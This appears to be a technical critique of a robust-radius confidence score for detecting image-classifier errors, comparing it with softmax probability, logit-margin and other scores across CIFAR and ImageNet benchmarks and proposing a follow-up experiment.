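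These numbers contradict some of Yan and Weng's descriptions. In the caption for the ImageNet results on their project page, they describe RAT with RR-BS as consistently better than the baselines. In the paper, they write that their method outperforms every rival confidence score on every combination of dataset and architecture. The second claim is nearly true if "their method" includes RAT with MSP, which has a better AUROC and AURC than MSP on the standard ImageNet network but a worse FPR95.

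OpenMix, which trains on blends of ordinary images and outliers, was the strongest rival training method. RAT with the radius had a lower AURC than OpenMix on three of the four CIFAR networks, but OpenMix was better on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet (34.39 against 39.10) and on ImageNet (65.53 against 71.85). With MSP instead of the radius, RAT did about as well as OpenMix on ImageNet, at 64.99. So RAT may be a useful training method even where the radius is a poor confidence score.

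### The standard WideResNet

Most people who want a confidence score already have a trained network and would rather not retrain it. For them the relevant test is on a standard network, and Yan and Weng provide only one. Assuming that their training comparison used the same standard WideResNet as their main benchmark, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000, calculated |
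|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8980 | 4.43 | 2.74 |
| ODIN | 0.9132 | 3.48 | 2.37 |
| Radius | 0.9261 | 4.08 | 2.07 |

The radius has the best AUROC and therefore the best AUGRC. ODIN beats it on AURC, which Yan and Weng chose as their main measure. The radius's AURC is only 0.35 better than MSP's, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.45. Here the radius has too many errors near the top of its ranking, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-100. I think the radius improved on MSP on this network about as much as a tuned temperature did.

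MSP also performed unusually badly on this WideResNet. On Yan and Weng's standard ResNet-110, its AUROC was 0.9238. Kalita and Singh report an average of 0.920 over 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, and Gogulapati measured 0.923 on a ResNet-18. The radius's 0.9261 on the WideResNet is therefore roughly what MSP achieves on other CIFAR-10 networks. AUROCs from different networks are not strictly comparable, because the networks make different errors. But the pattern would fit a radius that improves on MSP much less when MSP performs normally.

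### Why the advantage might shrink with more classes

On the five RAT-trained networks, the difference in AUROC between the radius and MSP falls as the number of classes grows, from +0.021 and +0.007 with ten classes to −0.001 and −0.006 with a hundred and −0.021 with a thousand. Yan and Weng do not explain this. Five networks are too few to confirm an explanation, but three seem plausible to me.

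The radius may lose information because it depends only on the nearest rival class. If the predicted class leads one rival by 6 logits and all the other classes by far more, its MSP is 0.998. If it leads every other class by 6, the MSP is 0.978 with ten classes but 0.29 with a thousand, because 999 small probabilities add up. The radius is the same in all these cases if the slopes are equal. The logit margin also excludes the other classes, so comparing it with MSP on the same ImageNet network would test this hypothesis with little compute. The hypothesis would be supported if the margin fell behind MSP by as much as the radius did.

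The radius estimate may also get worse with more classes. RR-BS searches in a single direction that combines the directions towards all the rival classes, and with more rivals that direction may be more likely to miss the nearest boundary. Replacing FGSM with PGD helped on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, but nobody seems to have tried it on ImageNet. If a stronger attack closed the gap there, the gap would be due to the estimator rather than the radius itself.

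The third possibility is that MSP gets better, rather than the radius getting worse. Fitting nearly all the training images encourages overconfidence, which can make MSP worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. ResNet-50 usually doesn't fit ImageNet that closely, so its probabilities may be more informative. Qin and colleagues similarly found that predictions for images near the decision boundary were relatively well calibrated on ImageNet. This hypothesis explains the CIFAR-100 results less well, since networks can usually fit nearly all of that training set too.

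ImageNet also differs from the CIFAR datasets in more than the number of classes. Its images are much larger, and Yan and Weng trained on it from pretrained weights with a milder form of Mixup. Neither image size nor architecture can explain the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because both datasets have 32 × 32 pixel images and Yan and Weng used the same two architectures on both. It would be informative to train one architecture on subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

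### Temperature and tied scores

Yan and Weng argue that the radius is easier to use because it needs less tuning. RR-BS and RR-Fast have only the temperature T to set and are less sensitive to it, while ODIN and DOCTOR have both T and ε. With 15 values of T and 12 of ε, ODIN and DOCTOR each have 180 combinations to try.

Having no temperature to tune makes the robust radius more convenient than ODIN and DOCTOR, but not than simpler scores. Plain MSP has no temperature to tune either, and Cattelan and Silva note that the logit margin's ranking doesn't depend on temperature. Yan and Weng also tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1,000, so some of the competing scores' sensitivity to temperature may come from values that few users would choose.

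Judging by their FPR95 figures, the competing methods also seem to have had a numerical problem. DOCTOR averaged 90.65% on the standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet, with a standard deviation of 16.19 points over three splits. Because FPR95 cannot exceed 100%, those numbers are possible only if DOCTOR scored 100% on two splits and about 72% on the third. On the ResNet-110, its average of 80.87% and standard deviation of 33.14 points imply 100% on two splits again and about 43% on the third. ODIN's average of 54.05% and standard deviation of 39.83 points on the same network would fit two results near 31% and one of 100%.

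An FPR95 of 100% means that catching 95% of the errors required rejecting every correct prediction. The cause is probably ties, because if more than 5% of the errors share the highest possible score, no threshold can reject enough of them without rejecting everything. Low temperatures make such ties common. At T = 0.2 the logits grow fivefold, and MSP rounds to 1 at an original logit gap of about 3.4 instead of 17. Yan and Weng do not report which temperatures the tuning selected, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the poor FPR95 of DOCTOR and ODIN comes partly from rounding, which a user could avoid by keeping the scores on a logarithmic scale.

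Temperature made no difference on ImageNet, where ODIN and MSP have identical results to the last digit, presumably because the tuning picked T = 1 for ODIN and the same ε for both. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a reason to expect such small effects. They divide the gap between a real score and a perfect ranking into several parts, including label noise that no score can remove, the limits of the classifier, and mistakes in the ordering. A new confidence score can reduce only the ordering mistakes. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. The radius, by contrast, could reorder images substantially, for better or worse.

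### Corrupted images

Yan and Weng also tested the radius on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 common types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images. They tuned every score on some of the clean images and tested it on corrupted versions of the rest. Their method beat the baselines on all 15 types by both AUROC and FPR95.

The paper doesn't specify whether the baselines ran on the RAT-trained network or on a standard one. If they ran on a standard network, the comparison again changes both the training and the score. RAT trains the network on slightly perturbed images, which could make its outputs more reliable on noisy pictures with any score. Tuning on clean images may also have disadvantaged ODIN and DOCTOR, because the best temperature can change with the corruption and these scores depend more on temperature.

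Kalita and Singh provide some independent support for using perturbations when images are noisy. They tested a consistency score based on how often a prediction stays the same under six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, and how much the confidence moves. The score was worse than MSP on clean images, but it beat the logit margin under the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and its advantage grew as MSP became more overconfident. This advantage did not carry over to types of shift that were absent when they fitted the method. The radius measures the worst small change instead of a few mild ones, so these findings make Yan and Weng's result more plausible but do not confirm it.

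### How hard MSP is to beat

Other recent benchmarks help show how surprising it would be for a new score to beat MSP. Kalita and Singh compared several scores on 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, training only the network's last layer. The average AUROCs were 0.876 for MSP, 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.870 for entropy, 0.819 for their consistency score and 0.804 for the largest logit alone. The consistency score did worse than MSP on all 16 combinations and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

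Adding a weak geometric signal can make a good confidence score worse. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Gogulapati combined MSP and entropy with the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. MSP alone had an AUROC of 0.9230, distance alone 0.8224, and all three combined 0.8814. The result comes from a single training run, and the distance is to a class average rather than a decision boundary.

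The most demanding recent test is by Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They compared MSP with 18 other scores on pretrained ImageNet networks, using corrupted pictures, drawings and other renditions, and unusually difficult photographs. None of these scores requires retraining. Their own method, CANARY, measures how untypical an image's features are for its predicted class, after removing the directions that vary most, and combines the result with MSP. The average AUROCs on three of the networks were:

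| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| DOCTOR | 0.8514 | 0.8520 | 0.8286 |
| Largest logit | 0.8016 | 0.8083 | 0.7854 |
| fDBD | 0.8150 | 0.8300 | 0.8106 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Apart from CANARY, only a combination that includes the softmax score beat MSP on any of the three networks, and only by 0.0002. CANARY's gains were small, between 0.0008 and 0.0088. They were largest on networks where MSP was weakest, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. This pattern could help explain why the radius gained so much on Yan and Weng's CIFAR-10 WideResNets, but it can't explain the results across datasets, where the radius did worst on the networks with the lowest MSP AUROC.

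fDBD is the closest relative of the radius in this comparison, because it estimates distances to decision boundaries among the network's final features. Over five ImageNet networks and 77 test conditions each, its AUROC matched or exceeded MSP's in only 40 of 385 cases. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, it beat MSP on both networks tested, with 0.8007 against 0.7915 on a ResNet-18 and 0.7996 against 0.7871 on a WideResNet.

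fDBD, another boundary distance, also did better on a small dataset and worse on ImageNet. It doesn't search for a perturbation in pixel space, so a poorly chosen attack direction can't explain its decline. This is modest evidence that RR-BS isn't the only cause of the radius's ImageNet result, though the two distances may fail for different reasons.

Other scores can beat MSP, especially with extra computation. On the 14 public CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. The confidence of this average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. The gain of 0.019 is nearly as large as the radius's gains of 0.028 and 0.021 on Yan and Weng's two CIFAR-10 WideResNets, and averaging needs no gradients. On another set of 13 networks, averaging only matched MSP. But RR-BS runs each image through the network 25 times,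 so averaging over altered copies is also worth considering for a user with enough computation to run RR-BS.

### A stronger baseline from the logits

The benchmark also leaves out some strong scores that need only a single forward pass. Cattelan and Silva tested many scores computed from the logits on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Some were accurate but had what Cattelan and Silva call a broken confidence estimator. With MSP as its confidence score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach a 2% error rate however many predictions the user rejected.

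Their best method first subtracts the average logit μ(x) from every logit and then divides by the overall size of the result:

C(x) = maxₖ (fₖ(x) − μ(x)) / ‖f(x) − μ(x)‖ₚ

The p-norm in the denominator is (Σₖ |fₖ(x) − μ(x)|^p)^(1/p). The user chooses p with labelled images, and one per class was enough. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate with 55.3% of its predictions accepted. Across the 84 classifiers, the method reduced a normalised form of AURC by up to 62%.

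This score shares the radius's main theoretical advantage: it doesn't change when logits are scaled unevenly across images, because the scale factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Computing it takes one forward pass and no gradient. If uneven scaling is why the radius beats MSP on some networks, this score should capture much of the same benefit. Neither Yan and Weng nor Shin and Kim included it.

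### Missing models and replications

The benchmark's only ImageNet model is a ResNet-50. Yan and Weng plotted radii for a vision transformer on ImageNet but did not compare the radius with MSP for that model. They also did not test any of the large pretrained models now used as general-purpose image classifiers, such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes.

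*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, without retraining them. The logit margin had a lower AUGRC than the largest logit in all nine comparisons, in line with the results on ordinary networks. But on a set of bird pictures, the margin depended heavily on whether the background suited the bird. With a threshold set to accept about 80% of all images, the share accepted from the worst-off group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower than the overall share. Using the largest logit instead reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among accepted predictions by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

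The radius could have the same problem, because a background that fits the predicted class may push an image farther from the decision boundary. AUROC and AURC would not reveal it, since both average over all images. Nobody appears to have measured the radius separately for different groups of images.

Yan and Weng made every direct comparison of the radius with MSP in these tables. They trained each network once, and I know of no independent replication. The differences between scores can be small enough for this to matter. Kuboyama found that choosing a confidence score for a pretrained classifier with certainty, allowing a loss of 0.0005 in AUGRC, took 50% to 67% of 10,000 labels. On the standard WideResNet, the calculated difference between the radius and ODIN is only 0.0003.

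A replication would not need RAT or any other training, because many pretrained ImageNet classifiers are publicly available. RR-Fast is also quick to compute. Comparing it with MSP, the logit margin and Cattelan and Silva's normalised score on a few dozen of these classifiers would show whether the radius's poor ImageNet result is typical.

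## Whether the radius adds anything to the network's outputs

MSP uses only part of the information in the logits, so the robust radius could beat MSP on some network and still add nothing to a better score computed from the same logits. The logit margin and Cattelan and Silva's normalised score are two such scores, and each takes a single forward pass. The radius is worth its extra computation only if it improves on the best score that can be computed from the logits.

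### When a perturbation score is redundant

Kalita and Singh prove a condition under which a perturbation score cannot improve on that best score. Take all the images to which a network gives one particular set of logits z. Some of these predictions are right and others are wrong. Now alter each image slightly and record the displacement Δ, which is how far each logit moves. The condition is that displacements have the same distribution for right and wrong predictions, whatever z is. The proof has four steps:

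1. A perturbation score depends only on z and Δ. Whether the label survives, for example, depends on which entry of z + Δ is largest.
2. Under the condition, Δ says nothing more about correctness once z is known, so P(right | z, Δ) = P(right | z). The same holds for any score computed from z and Δ.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, ranking predictions by their probability of being right gives the highest AUROC that the available information allows.
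4. That probability is the same with or without Δ, so the highest achievable AUROC is too.

The best score in this argument is P(right | z), which is generally not MSP. Nobody knows this probability exactly for a real network, but we can estimate it from labelled examples.

The same proof works with the radius in place of Δ. The first-order formula approximates the radius as the smallest ratio of a logit gap to its local slope. Images with the same logits have the same gaps, so their radii can differ only through the slopes or through curvature, which the formula ignores. The radius can therefore add information only if slope or curvature differs between right and wrong predictions with the same logits.

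Suppose a two-class network gives 200 images the same logits, with a gap of 3. Half the images have a slope of 600 and a radius of 0.005, and the other half have a slope of 3,000 and a radius of 0.001. If ten predictions in each half are wrong, the radius adds nothing. If four predictions in the first half and 16 in the second are wrong, ranking the 200 images by radius gives an AUROC of 0.67. Any score computed from the logits alone is the same for all 200 images, so its AUROC is 0.5.

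### Slope, probability and error

The logits don't determine the slope. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves this with a simple two-class classifier:

f₁(x) = A − n (x − x₀) · u and f₂(x) = 0

Here u is a unit vector, and A and n are any positive numbers. The logit gap at x₀ is A, and the boundary is an L2 distance of A/n away. The same gap, and so the same confidence, can therefore occur with any radius.

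*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives a related bound for deep networks. It replaces the single constant in the earlier Lipschitz certificate with one that holds only near the image, so two images with equal margins can have different guaranteed radii. Neither result shows that slopes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

Studies of sensitivity come closer, but they often mix the slope with the probabilities. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, separate the two for a two-class network. They measure how strongly the softmax distribution responds to a tiny change in the image, and show that the response in the most sensitive direction is proportional to

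p₁p₂ ‖∇g(x)‖₂²

where g is the logit gap. The factor p₁p₂ depends only on the gap. It is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6, a hundred times smaller. Predictions with small gaps would therefore look more sensitive even if the slope were the same everywhere, and such predictions are also more often wrong. A link between softmax sensitivity and error does not establish that the slope adds anything to the logits.

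In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks and measured the norm of the Jacobian, here the matrix of derivatives of the softmax probabilities with respect to the pixels. They report that this norm can help to predict correctness at individual test points. But these derivatives contain the same factor p₁p₂. The derivatives of the logits predicted test performance less well, which would make sense if much of the signal came from the probabilities.

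*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) found that, for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, high Jacobian norms were more common among misclassified images. This pattern would help the radius detect errors. But the correlation between the norm and the loss was only 0.03, and the comparison did not match images by their logits.

### Six mild changes to each image

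Kalita and Singh ran the most direct test of the redundancy condition, using six image changes of the kind that occur in ordinary use: a 2-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, weak Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two quantities, the share of changes that leave the label the same and 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

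They made 201 evaluations, using three random seeds for each combination of network and dataset. "Frozen" networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only their last layer was trained on the new dataset. The AUROCs for detecting errors on unaltered images were:

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
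| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Mixed set of 13 architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 |

Consistency was 0.057 below MSP on the frozen convolutional networks (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The gap was only 0.016 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, where consistency beat MSP in three of 42 evaluations.

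A weak score can still improve a strong one if it detects errors that the strong one misses, so these averages don't show that the weaker score is redundant. Kalita and Singh therefore compared images with similar logit margins. For each of the 84 evaluations of frozen convolutional networks and transformers, they sorted 1,000 images into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they checked whether errors had larger logit displacements than correct predictions.

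The displacement had an average AUROC of 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. The share of changes that left the label the same had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.535. Adding both to a logistic model based on the margin raised the model's AUROC by 0.003. On the convolutional networks, the displacement had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02). Images with small margins moved about as far as others, but their labels changed more often because a smaller movement was enough to change them.

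This test leaves out cases where a new score would be most useful. Kalita and Singh included a group only if it had at least five correct and five wrong predictions. A frozen transformer with 98% accuracy makes about 20 errors on 1,000 images, most of them probably at small margins. Groups with large margins would then have too few errors to be included, so the test would miss the most confident errors.

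A separate check used only predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, about 600 images with 15 errors per evaluation. The logit margin was still the best of the three scores, with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.692 for the full consistency score and 0.508 for label stability, though 15 errors per evaluation is a small sample.

The margin alone can provide a guarantee of stability. Kalita and Singh measured displacements on unlabelled images and used them to set a threshold on the margin, so that at most 5% of new images would both have a margin above the threshold and change label under any of the six changes. About 23% of images had margins above it, and 98.9% of those predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The rule requires no altered copies of the new image.

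### Everyday changes and worst-case changes

All of this applies to the radius only by analogy, because these experiments used random noise and the radius depends on the worst possible small change. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, about 11 times the median radius of correct predictions on Yan and Weng's ordinary ResNet-18, yet it changed only 6.1% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions on CIFAR-10. The networks differ, but the contrast is consistent with what Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

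How far the logits move under noise reflects an average over directions. Novak and colleagues show that for tiny Gaussian noise, the expected squared change in the outputs is proportional to the sum of all the squared derivatives. The radius instead depends on the steepest direction towards the nearest rival class. Right and wrong predictions could have the same average sensitivity but different slopes in that steepest direction.

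Kalita and Singh also found large differences between everyday changes. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed 21.7% of labels and the brightness change only 2.8%, although JPEG compression moved images about half as far (an L2 distance of 9.3 against 19.1 at the network's input). When they strengthened all six everyday changes on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the consistency score became a worse detector, and its AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

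The rotation analogy is more convincing as a warning about intuition. Predictions that change under a tiny rotation are wrong more often, as one would expect, but the margin already accounts for nearly all of that association. The same could be true of predictions near a decision boundary. It may well be true on adversarially trained networks, because the margin and the radius rank most images in nearly the same order there.

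### Noisy and attacked images

The redundancy condition can fail when the logits are distorted. On the four noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points.

Blur was the most useful single change on noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Kalita and Singh explain that blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Two images with the same logits can therefore respond differently to blur, depending on whether the noise or the object produced those logits.

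The benefit required labelled examples of similar corruptions. Adding consistency to a confidence-based model raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the model had trained on the same corruption, and by 0.067 when it had trained on other types of noise and other corruptions. Without any noisy training examples, the gain was at most 0.009.

It's unclear whether the radius would benefit in the same way. A worst-case perturbation doesn't clean up a noisy picture, so the explanation for blur doesn't apply to the radius.

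Attacked images gave the largest difference. Kalita and Singh used PGD to alter images for 14 CIFAR-10 networks and tested how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones:

| Attack size (L∞) | MSP | Consistency score | Movement of final features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

MSP fell below chance because the attack makes the network assign a very high probability to a wrong class. The last column measures how far the network's final features move under the same six mild changes. An attacker who knows about such a detector can defeat it.

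An attacked image's radius can be no larger than the attack, because the original image lies within that distance and has a different label. For an attack of size 2/255, this limit is about 0.0078, nearly nine times the median radius of correct predictions on the ordinary ResNet-18. An attacked image could therefore lie farther from the boundary than most clean images do, and the radius could fail in the same way as MSP.

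### Steep images at a given confidence

The Adversarial Distance method of Bennette and colleagues comes closer to testing the radius itself. It looks for errors among images that are closer to the boundary than others with similar confidence. All three of their networks had two classes, which makes the test stricter because the softmax confidence then determines the logit gap exactly. If an image is unusually close to the boundary for its confidence, its logit gap must shrink unusually steeply somewhere between the image and the boundary. The method therefore looks for errors among images with ordinary gaps but steep slopes, where the radius could add information to the network's outputs.

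Bennette and colleagues measured success by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores:

errors found / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the confidence of the i-th selected prediction. Twenty predictions with 95% confidence should include one error, so finding four gives a ratio of 4, about what the method reached on the cat and dog task.

Bennette and colleagues' method had the highest average ratio of errors found to errors expected on all three tasks. On the face task, the other methods also found nearly twice as many errors as expected, because the switch from colour to grey photographs had made the network overconfident. On this task, only the method's lead over the others is evidence for using distance. The network's confidence was similar on the images the method selected and on randomly selected ones, so the method did not simply choose less certain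 predictions.

A strong effect in a small group can have little influence on AUROC, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the AUROC of 0.515 that Kalita and Singh found at a fixed margin. Suppose 5% of 2,000 predictions are wrong, and the 20 images closest to the boundary for their confidence contain four errors instead of one. If distance is unrelated to errors among the other 1,980 images, its AUROC at fixed confidence is only about 0.516. Both studies are therefore compatible with extra information limited to a few unusually steep images.

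That could still help someone who can check only a few dozen confident predictions, but it would do little for a system that has to rank every prediction. The effect may also be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Bennette and colleagues built a source of confident errors into each of their tasks. They averaged results across 1,000 random selections of test images but used only one trained network per task, so the averages don't show how much the effect varies between networks.

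### Among confident predictions

Yan and Weng tested the radius on high-confidence predictions, where overconfidence should hurt MSP most. They kept only predictions whose softmax probability exceeded a threshold, and measured each score's AUROC as they raised the threshold. AUROC fell for every score, but it fell less for the radius than for the others. They conclude that overconfidence affects the radius less, and offer this as the reason it performs better.

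Some of the difference follows from the image selection. Keeping only predictions with high MSP removes most of the variation in MSP, so performance should drop most for MSP and the scores most closely related to it. A smaller drop is also weak evidence by itself, because a score whose performance starts near 0.5 has little room to drop.

The level of the curves is more informative. If MSP captured all the information about whether a prediction is correct, and a higher MSP always meant a better chance of being right, no other score could have a higher AUROC in any range of confidence. The radius had the higher AUROC on Yan and Weng's CIFAR-10 WideResNets. If its AUROC fell less than MSP's among confident predictions on such a network, its lead would be larger there, which would show that the radius contains information that MSP lacks.

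The logits could still contain the same information as the radius. Yan and Weng did not include the logit margin in this test, and ties from rounding may again have worsened the results for ODIN and DOCTOR. They also plot the results without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how large an advantage the margin would have to explain.

The training procedure of Qin and colleagues shows the same ambiguity. They wanted to soften the labels of less reliable training images, and sorted the images by radius because the softmax confidence was close to 100% on nearly all of them. The radius clearly varied among images with nearly the same confidence, but the logit margins probably did too, since a confidence of 99.9% corresponds to a margin of about 7 and a confidence of 99.9999% to one of about 14.

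### What happens when scores are combined

Combining a new score with MSP is a better test of whether it adds information than comparing the two. Shin and Kim scored images by the distance between their final features and those of training images. Measuring distance only to training images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when each version was combined with MSP.

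Shin and Kim explain that class-based distances mostly measure how well an image fits its predicted class, which MSP already reflects. The part of the features outside the directions that vary most remained useful. They suggest, but did not test, boundary distance as a possible addition for detecting confident errors that look typical of the wrong class, which their own method can't detect.

A poorly designed combination of scores can give a misleading result. As noted earlier, AUROC dropped when Gogulapati added a feature distance to MSP and entropy by fitting a logistic model to all three scores. Even if the distance was useless, a better model would have given it no weight, so the drop reflects the fitted model as well as the distance.

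The limited data may have contributed, since only 76 of the 1,000 images used for fitting were misclassified. The scale of the combination's inputs is another likely cause. If nearly all the remaining probability is on one rival class, predictions with MSPs of 0.999 and 0.99999 differ in entropy by less than 0.01, so their order in a linear combination depends mostly on the distance. Logit margins avoid this problem, because the same two predictions have margins of about 7 and 11.5.

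### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether the exact or estimated radius improves a good model based on the logits. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and a large set of labelled images that it did not train on.
2. Record the logits of each image and estimate its radius with a strong attack.
3. Fit a model that predicts from the logits alone whether each prediction is correct.
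4. Fit the same kind of model to the logits and the radius together.
5. Compare the two models on images that neither has used, and repeat this across networks and datasets.

The first model needs more than MSP as input, because otherwise an improvement from the radius could come from information that the logits already contain. Its inputs should include the gaps between the top logit and several others, the predicted class, the entropy and the normalised score. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* recommends another summary of the logits, the free energy, −log Σₖ exp(fₖ). Alone, it was a poor score on Kalita and Singh's frozen convolutional networks, with an AUROC of 0.784, but it could still help when combined with the other inputs.

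The radius is best entered as a logarithm. With two classes, the first-order formula becomes

log ρ ≈ log(logit gap) − log(local slope)

If a logistic model of whether a prediction is correct already includes the logarithm of the gap, adding log ρ can isolate the effect of the slope. A positive coefficient on log ρ would mean that steeper predictions are more often wrong at the same gap. With more than two classes, a flexible method such as boosted decision trees would be safer, because the nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up.

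As a control against false improvements, one can shuffle the radii among images with nearly the same logits and fit the second model again. Shuffling preserves any link between the radius and the logits but destroys any further link with correctness, so the real radii should do better than the shuffled ones if they add anything.

Comparing the strong attack with RR-Fast would also help. If RR-Fast improved the model but the more accurate radius from the strong attack didn't, distance would be unlikely to explain the improvement. RR-Fast uses the logits after a step that can be many times the radius, so it might work by testing how the network responds to one particular change to the image.

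The experiment needs many misclassified images, since the earlier estimates put the sampling error in AUROC at about 0.012 with 190 of them and 0.0025 with 9,000. Comparing both models on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but an improvement as small as the 0.003 that Kalita and Singh found would still be hard to confirm on a single accurate CIFAR-10 network. ImageNet is more suitable, and the radius could still add information to the logits there despite its lower AUROC.

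Computing the radii would be practical. At the speed FAB reached in Yan and Weng's test, it would process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in less than ten minutes. Qin and colleagues already estimated radii for the whole test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so a study like theirs would only need to also save the logits and fit the two models.
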